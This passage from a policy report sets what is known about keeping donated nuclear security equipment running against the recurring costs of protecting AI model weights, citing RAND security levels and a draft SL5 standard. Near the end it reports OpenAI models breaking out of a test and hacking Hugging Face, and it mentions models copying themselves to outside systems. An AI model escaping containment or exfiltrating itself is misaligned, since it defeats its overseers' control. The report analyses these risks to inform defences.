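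Russian sites were later believed to have maintained their fences better than their inventories. This belief fits the explanation above, because many managers had asked for fences, but it fits the argument about inconvenience equally well.

Equipment chosen by a donor can suit the recipient. At Rotterdam, for example, the Dutch government expanded on the donated monitors. Recipients also sometimes choose badly, as they did with the ineffective equipment around the edge of two Russian sites. If a donor always gives recipients what they want, the equipment may be well maintained but in the wrong place.

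The committee considered the Russian Navy's fuel sites a particular success. It credited the navy's committed leaders, a small group of American specialists who stayed with the programme for years, and Russian intermediaries from the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre. Committed leadership doesn't quite fit any of the five explanations, and a donor can't easily supply it.

### Why the cases cannot settle the causes

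NNSA did not choose its partners at random. Some of the governments that asked to join or offered to share the cost would probably have maintained their monitors under almost any arrangement. Recipients were funding upkeep at 79 per cent of fixed sites in 2015, but we can't judge from that figure how well NNSA's handover method works.

Wealth, threat and commitment also tend to go together. The Netherlands was rich and wanted to scan all its trade. Afghanistan was poor and corrupt, and in 2014 it lost American advisers, maintenance contractors and combat support. Each case fits several explanations, so neither is a good test of any one of them. Even comparing Kabul airport with the four other Afghan posts is difficult, because an airport in the capital presumably had better electricity, closer supervision and more technicians nearby.

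The length of American support is an especially misleading explanation for why some recipients stop maintaining their equipment, because NNSA gives extra time to countries it expects to struggle, such as the two near a war. If those countries later neglect their monitors more often than others, longer support will seem to have caused the neglect, even if the cause was the difficulties that led NNSA to extend it.

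Some equipment is lost to war or the seizure of territory, not to a recipient's lack of commitment. By 2016 the Ukrainian government was no longer operating 84 American-funded portal monitors, according to GAO. Fifty-five were in Crimea, which Russia had seized, and fighting had destroyed the other 29.

A better test would compare similar crossings in a country that took over the bills at some of them a year or two before the others. Researchers could then see whether repairs slowed or officers followed up fewer alarms after the change. NNSA has collected daily data from many monitors, so it may have some of the necessary records, but no such study appears to have been published.

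### Does sharing the cost create commitment?

The eight ports that GAO visited for its 2012 audit allow a rough check of NNSA's claim that it does. The table below compares each host country's formal contribution with NNSA's estimate of how many containers the port scanned.

| Port | Host country's share of the cost | Containers scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Zeebrugge, Belgium | 47% | 75% |
| Antwerp, Belgium | 17% | 73% |
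| Barcelona, Spain | 14% | 55% |
| Manzanillo International Terminal, Panama | 2% | 10% |
| Caucedo, Dominican Republic | None | 99% |
| Kingston, Jamaica | None | 85% |
| Balboa, Panama | None | 20% |
| Colón Container Terminal, Panama | None | 5% |

The four ports with a formal contribution scanned 53 per cent of their containers on average, and the four without scanned 52 per cent. When the Panamanian ports are excluded because of their unusual layout, the averages are 92 per cent for ports without a contribution and 68 per cent for those with one.

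The figures for these eight ports do not support NNSA's claim about cost sharing. Belgium paid nearly half the cost at Zeebrugge, but officers there still made limited use of secondary scanning. However, eight ports are far too few to show that cost sharing has no effect, GAO could not verify the contributions, and the table leaves out informal help.

Sharing the running costs might work better than sharing the cost of construction, because the recipient then has to find the money every year. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have tested it.

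### What is known about the other remedies

**Enforced national rules** have strong support from experts, but there are no before-and-after figures from the nuclear sites. The closest evidence is a funding requirement placed on Georgia by a donor, the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), rather than by a regulator. Spending rose while the requirement was in force, and the budget fell afterwards. One can't attribute the whole pattern to MCC, because the World Bank had set a similar condition and the 2012 budget was still above the $56 million that MCC had reported for 2010.

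The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) to find a way to keep some influence over repairs after its agreements end. MCC commissioned two studies on making its projects last, but GAO found no evidence that MCC had created any new way to influence repairs.

**Local repair firms** would probably fix monitors faster than foreign ones, leaving fewer out of action at any time. The National Research Council recommended that Russian firms make and service more of the equipment, and that sites manage these firms themselves. No published comparison of local and foreign repair times exists, and local firms will also stop coming if nobody pays them.

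Prepaid maintenance protects a recipient from sudden cuts in the donor's budget. NNSA chose it for this reason at some seaports in 2012, but GAO doesn't say what happened when the prepaid contracts ended. The Afghan case is discouraging, because the scanners did not keep working after about eight years of American-funded maintenance ended.

The evidence for simpler equipment is stronger. In Benin, the new jetty was already keeping sand out of the port while the security system and fire station still lacked staff. The concrete blocks over Mayak's plutonium also work without operators. The National Research Council recommended sturdy equipment that uses little electricity and is cheap to maintain. But simple equipment can do only part of the work. A concrete block delays a thief, but it can't detect an employee taking small amounts of plutonium from a laboratory.

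Donors can continue to provide a small amount of long-term support, such as help desks, data checks and occasional visits. The National Research Council's committee wanted a few American specialists to keep visiting Russian sites for several years after handover. Such support could reveal problems early, but no one has compared recipients that received it with similar ones that did not.

### Should the donor keep paying?

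Supporters of continued aid argue that a small payment protects a large investment and preserves access. Harrington told Congress that NNSA's relationships with its partners also gave it important insights into smuggling. Two cases support staying involved. The Afghan scanners failed soon after the advisers left, and a Russian facility fell into disrepair when American visits stopped.

A finance ministry may have little reason to budget for something if it expects the United States to pay. In Russia, some sites reportedly kept uranium because they expected more American money. But Sri Lanka and Colombia eventually took over their monitors, though both had asked for longer support.

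A firm end date also has drawbacks. MCC's agreements cannot last more than five years, and GAO blamed the rush to meet the deadline for some of the defects in the Georgian road. Much of the repair work was then left until after the deadline, when MCC no longer had the authority to insist on it.

The National Research Council proposed a compromise in which Russia and its G8 partners would pay about $500 million into a ten-year fund that gradually shifted the cost of nuclear security to the Russian government. The fund would average about $50 million a year, half of what NNSA spent on sustainability in Russia in fiscal year 2009.

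A gradual reduction does not have to cost the donor more than a sudden stop. If upkeep costs $1 million a year, a donor that pays the full amount for five years and then leaves will spend $5 million. If it instead pays 90 per cent in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after that, it will spend $4.5 million over ten years. The recipient then has to find $100,000 in the first year, so the donor learns very early whether the recipient will pay.

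This works only if the donor is prepared to let a bill go unpaid. It can probably do so at a quiet border crossing, where going a few months without a working monitor is a tolerable risk. At a store of plutonium, the donor will be tempted to pay for the repair itself, and the recipient knows this. So the case for continued aid is strongest at the sites where a recipient can put off its own spending and most safely expect the donor to step in. Regular visits would let the donor see whether the recipient was putting off spending, but they need the recipient's permission, which Russia withdrew in 2014.

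## What does this record suggest about the cost of protecting AI model weights?

The weights of advanced AI models, like nuclear material, are dangerous and attractive to thieves. Companies will need to staff, repair and replace their defences for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Nobody appears to have published the annual cost of doing this, so the nuclear record can't be checked against a real budget. It can still suggest which expenses a first budget is likely to leave out and which precautions people are likely to drop.

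### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough suitable chips and the software to run them can use the model without going through its developer. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A thief could in some cases gain full use of it for a tiny fraction of the training cost, according to RAND research quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024).

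The thief would also escape the developer's supervision. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone with the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

### Five levels of security

RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the usual scale for measuring these defences. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, proposed five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises roughly as follows:

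- SL1 can probably stop amateurs.
- SL2 can probably stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations.

The scale described what each level should achieve, and later work has turned parts of it into instructions. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls, which RAND expects a company could introduce in six to 12 months. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of anything public, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

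Experts disagree about whether SL5 is a sensible goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security against a superpower implausible, partly because many AI researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. It recommends defending against terrorists and ideological insiders instead. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company or government could build an SL5 facility today with proven technology, but only for running finished models. The facility would also need limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. Those restrictions would suit a national security agency better than a company with millions of customers.

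Companies' actual practices are harder to establish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some companies have committed to protecting their weights against cybercriminals and insiders, and others have made no public commitment. Anthropic's rules at the end of 2025 covered criminal groups, employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods, but not states using new kinds of attack, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The speaker in a 2025 talk, *Security*, said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

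### What a company buys once and what it keeps paying for

The one large public estimate is for construction. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. That figure presumably includes chips, buildings and power that an ordinary data centre would also need, so it doesn't measure the added cost of security.

The table below divides the work into what a company sets up and what it has to repeat. It draws on the draft SL5 standard and Nevo's essay, and some entries are inferences from them.

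| Work | Set-up | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sensors, alarms and activity logs | People who watch them and respond at any hour |
| Patching | A list of approved software and a system for signing code | Testing and signing every change |
| Staff vetting | Rules, interviewers and levels of access | Checks on new staff and continued monitoring of existing staff |
| Testing by hired attackers | Agreement on what they may attack | Repeated exercises, and repairs after each one |
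| Hardware replacement | Secure chips, encryption devices and shielded racks | New equipment when the old wears out or becomes vulnerable |
| Incident response | A plan and a trained team | Drills, investigations and recovery |

No row seems to have a public annual figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources its security would need, though even that estimate is more information than most outsiders have.

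Some security rules create recurring staff costs. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present in the most protected areas. Staffing one such area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. If each employee costs the company $200,000 a year, an illustrative figure, that is about $1.7 million a year for one area, excluding equipment.

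Patching also becomes more expensive as security improves. An engineer can update an ordinary computer in minutes. The draft standard requires every piece of code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters a "weight enclave", an isolated system with direct access to the weights. A company that cuts its testing staff will either patch more slowly or start signing code it hasn't tested.

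Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies act as hired attackers and test important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception and previously unknown software flaws. The government would presumably pay for the attacks, but the AI company would have to fix whatever each test revealed.

In 2001 the Department of Energy expected to spend almost as much on helping Russia run its nuclear security systems as on finishing their installation. That ratio can't be applied to data centres, where the equipment and wages are quite different. But a plan for protecting model weights that includes only construction costs could be leaving out running costs of a similar size.

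### The cost of keeping an option open

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but do not ask them to operate at that level now. This is cheaper and less disruptive than running at SL5 from the start, but some preparation can't wait because chip makers need years to develop new security features. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that building security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

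Unused preparations have running costs too. NNSA, for example, had to pay to store radiation detectors it hadn't installed. A company with a shielded building but no vetted staff and no recent drill might find six months too short to make the change. It would have to rehearse now and then to know whether it can still make the change in time, which costs money and interrupts research.

### Who would pay

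An AI company should be less likely than a Russian institute or a Panamanian port to neglect its defences. It owns the weights, loses money if a competitor steals them, and usually pays for its own security, so there may be no donor and no handover.

But the company bears only part of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system to exploit in wartime, which would not harm the company in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. The terminal operators had even less incentive, since they saw no benefit in scanning containers.

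A government could pay instead. Nevo suggests government ownership of the most secure data centres, with partnerships like those at the Department of Energy's laboratories running them. This would avoid a handover, but upkeep would depend on annual budgets. Doubts about whether the Megaports programme worked contributed to the cut proposed in 2012. Weight security could face the same doubts, because its successes are mostly thefts that don't happen.

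IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West, partly because energy is scarce and permits are slow at home. It considers those sites especially vulnerable. If an American agency or company paid for the initial defences there and expected a local operator to maintain them, the nuclear record would apply fairly directly.

Proposed international agreements focus on what states must require. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring information security audits for models above a computing power threshold, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article II of the proposed treaty would require developers of systems above a lower "danger threshold" to show that they follow appropriate safeguards,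 such as information security requirements.

These provisions create duties but don't fund them. It is unclear who would pay to run the defences in a country that could not afford them, or whether anyone would pay after the equipment was in place. A treaty that funded only installation would risk repeating the problem that NNSA spent years trying to solve. A better treaty would set out each side's share of the yearly costs, gradually reduce the donor's share, and have inspectors check that the recipient paid the rest.

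### What carries over from the nuclear record

Several works compare AI with nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares leaks of model weights and research ideas to leaks of nuclear weapon designs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, and treats nuclear accounting records as a useful example for tracking chips. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines American security rules in seven areas, including nuclear power, for lessons that might apply to AI. The comparison with donated fences and portal monitors is this report's own inference.

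The comparison is strongest where security gets in the way of people's jobs. Russian employees left a gate open because the combination locks were a nuisance. The draft SL5 standard would be a much bigger nuisance, because it would ban researchers from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave. They would have to finish the code outside, wait for someone to test and sign it, and start again if it failed. Someone will ask for an exception before an important deadline, and a security officer will have to refuse while competitors are releasing new models.

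Alarms raise a similar difficulty. Under the draft standard, software would screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt an AI model and hold back anything suspicious for human review. The company could have staff review all the suspicious items or only a sample, depending partly on how many they could handle and how often the software was wrong. This is reasonable, but customs officers at the seaports had similar discretion and rarely followed up alarms. The sample needs a minimum size that a busy manager can't reduce.

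Enforcement also has to be maintained. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators enforcing American health privacy rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The government's authority to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023. A law requiring strong security for model weights could likewise remain in force after the inspectors had gone, or lapse while companies were still training dangerous models. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because too little performance data is public.

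Simple defences, like the concrete blocks at Mayak, may last longer than complicated ones. For model weights, the nearest equivalent is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. IAPS points out that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, far too much to memorise or recite. A limit of one megabit per second would give guards about 93 days to notice someone copying one terabyte, compared with about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second.

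However, a network is easier to change than a concrete block. The draft standard acknowledges that its limit might make training one model across several sites infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted drives. The company would therefore have a strong commercial reason to raise the limit, and that one change could undo most of the protection.

### Copies, short leads and faster attackers

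Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen material is no longer where it was. If a storeroom should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium and holds 92, an inventory will reveal the shortfall. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Weight security therefore depends more on monitoring who uses the data and what leaves the building. This work is recurring, and an occasional inventory can't make up for months without it.

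The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because a careful thief would leave no gap in the inventory, and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

Police can seize stolen uranium and return it to a guarded store, but nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once someone publishes them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. A security lapse of a few weeks could therefore do permanent damage, even if the company then repaired everything.

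On the other hand, weights may not need guarding for as long as plutonium, which will remain usable in weapons for thousands of years. A model's lead over its rivals can be short. The Chinese company Moonshot says that Kimi K3, whose weights are public, trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. American officials accuse Moonshot of training on the outputs of American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from this. Either way, rivals can close much of a gap without stealing any weights.

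Attackers can also steal the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. Spending ever more to protect the weights makes little sense if a competitor can learn the method from a conversation.

Protection may be expensive even when a company's lead is short. The company will probably have a newer model to guard by the time the old one loses its value, so it will still need the staff and buildings. The lead may also grow. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage, and Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about models that can automate AI research, since these might help their owner pull further ahead.

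The last difference is how quickly attackers improve. A smuggler in 2026 can shield uranium from a portal monitor in much the same way as in 2006, but AI is changing what a hacker can do. Nevo expects AI to help both sides but warns that attackers could adopt new tools faster, because defenders often have to evaluate and approve a tool before using it on critical systems.

An attacker also needs to find only one flaw, while the company has to test each repair before installing it. The models themselves may become attackers. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The draft SL5 standard treats a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, but it doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

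The sooner attackers defeat a company's defences, the more often it has to replace them and the more protection costs over time. Unlike a portal monitor, which lasts until it wears out, a digital defence can become useless while still in perfect condition because someone has found a way around it. If a company spends $100 million on defences that last 13 years, the life originally expected of American portal monitors, replacement costs about $7.7 million a year. If attackers make the same defences obsolete in three years, it costs about $33 million a year.
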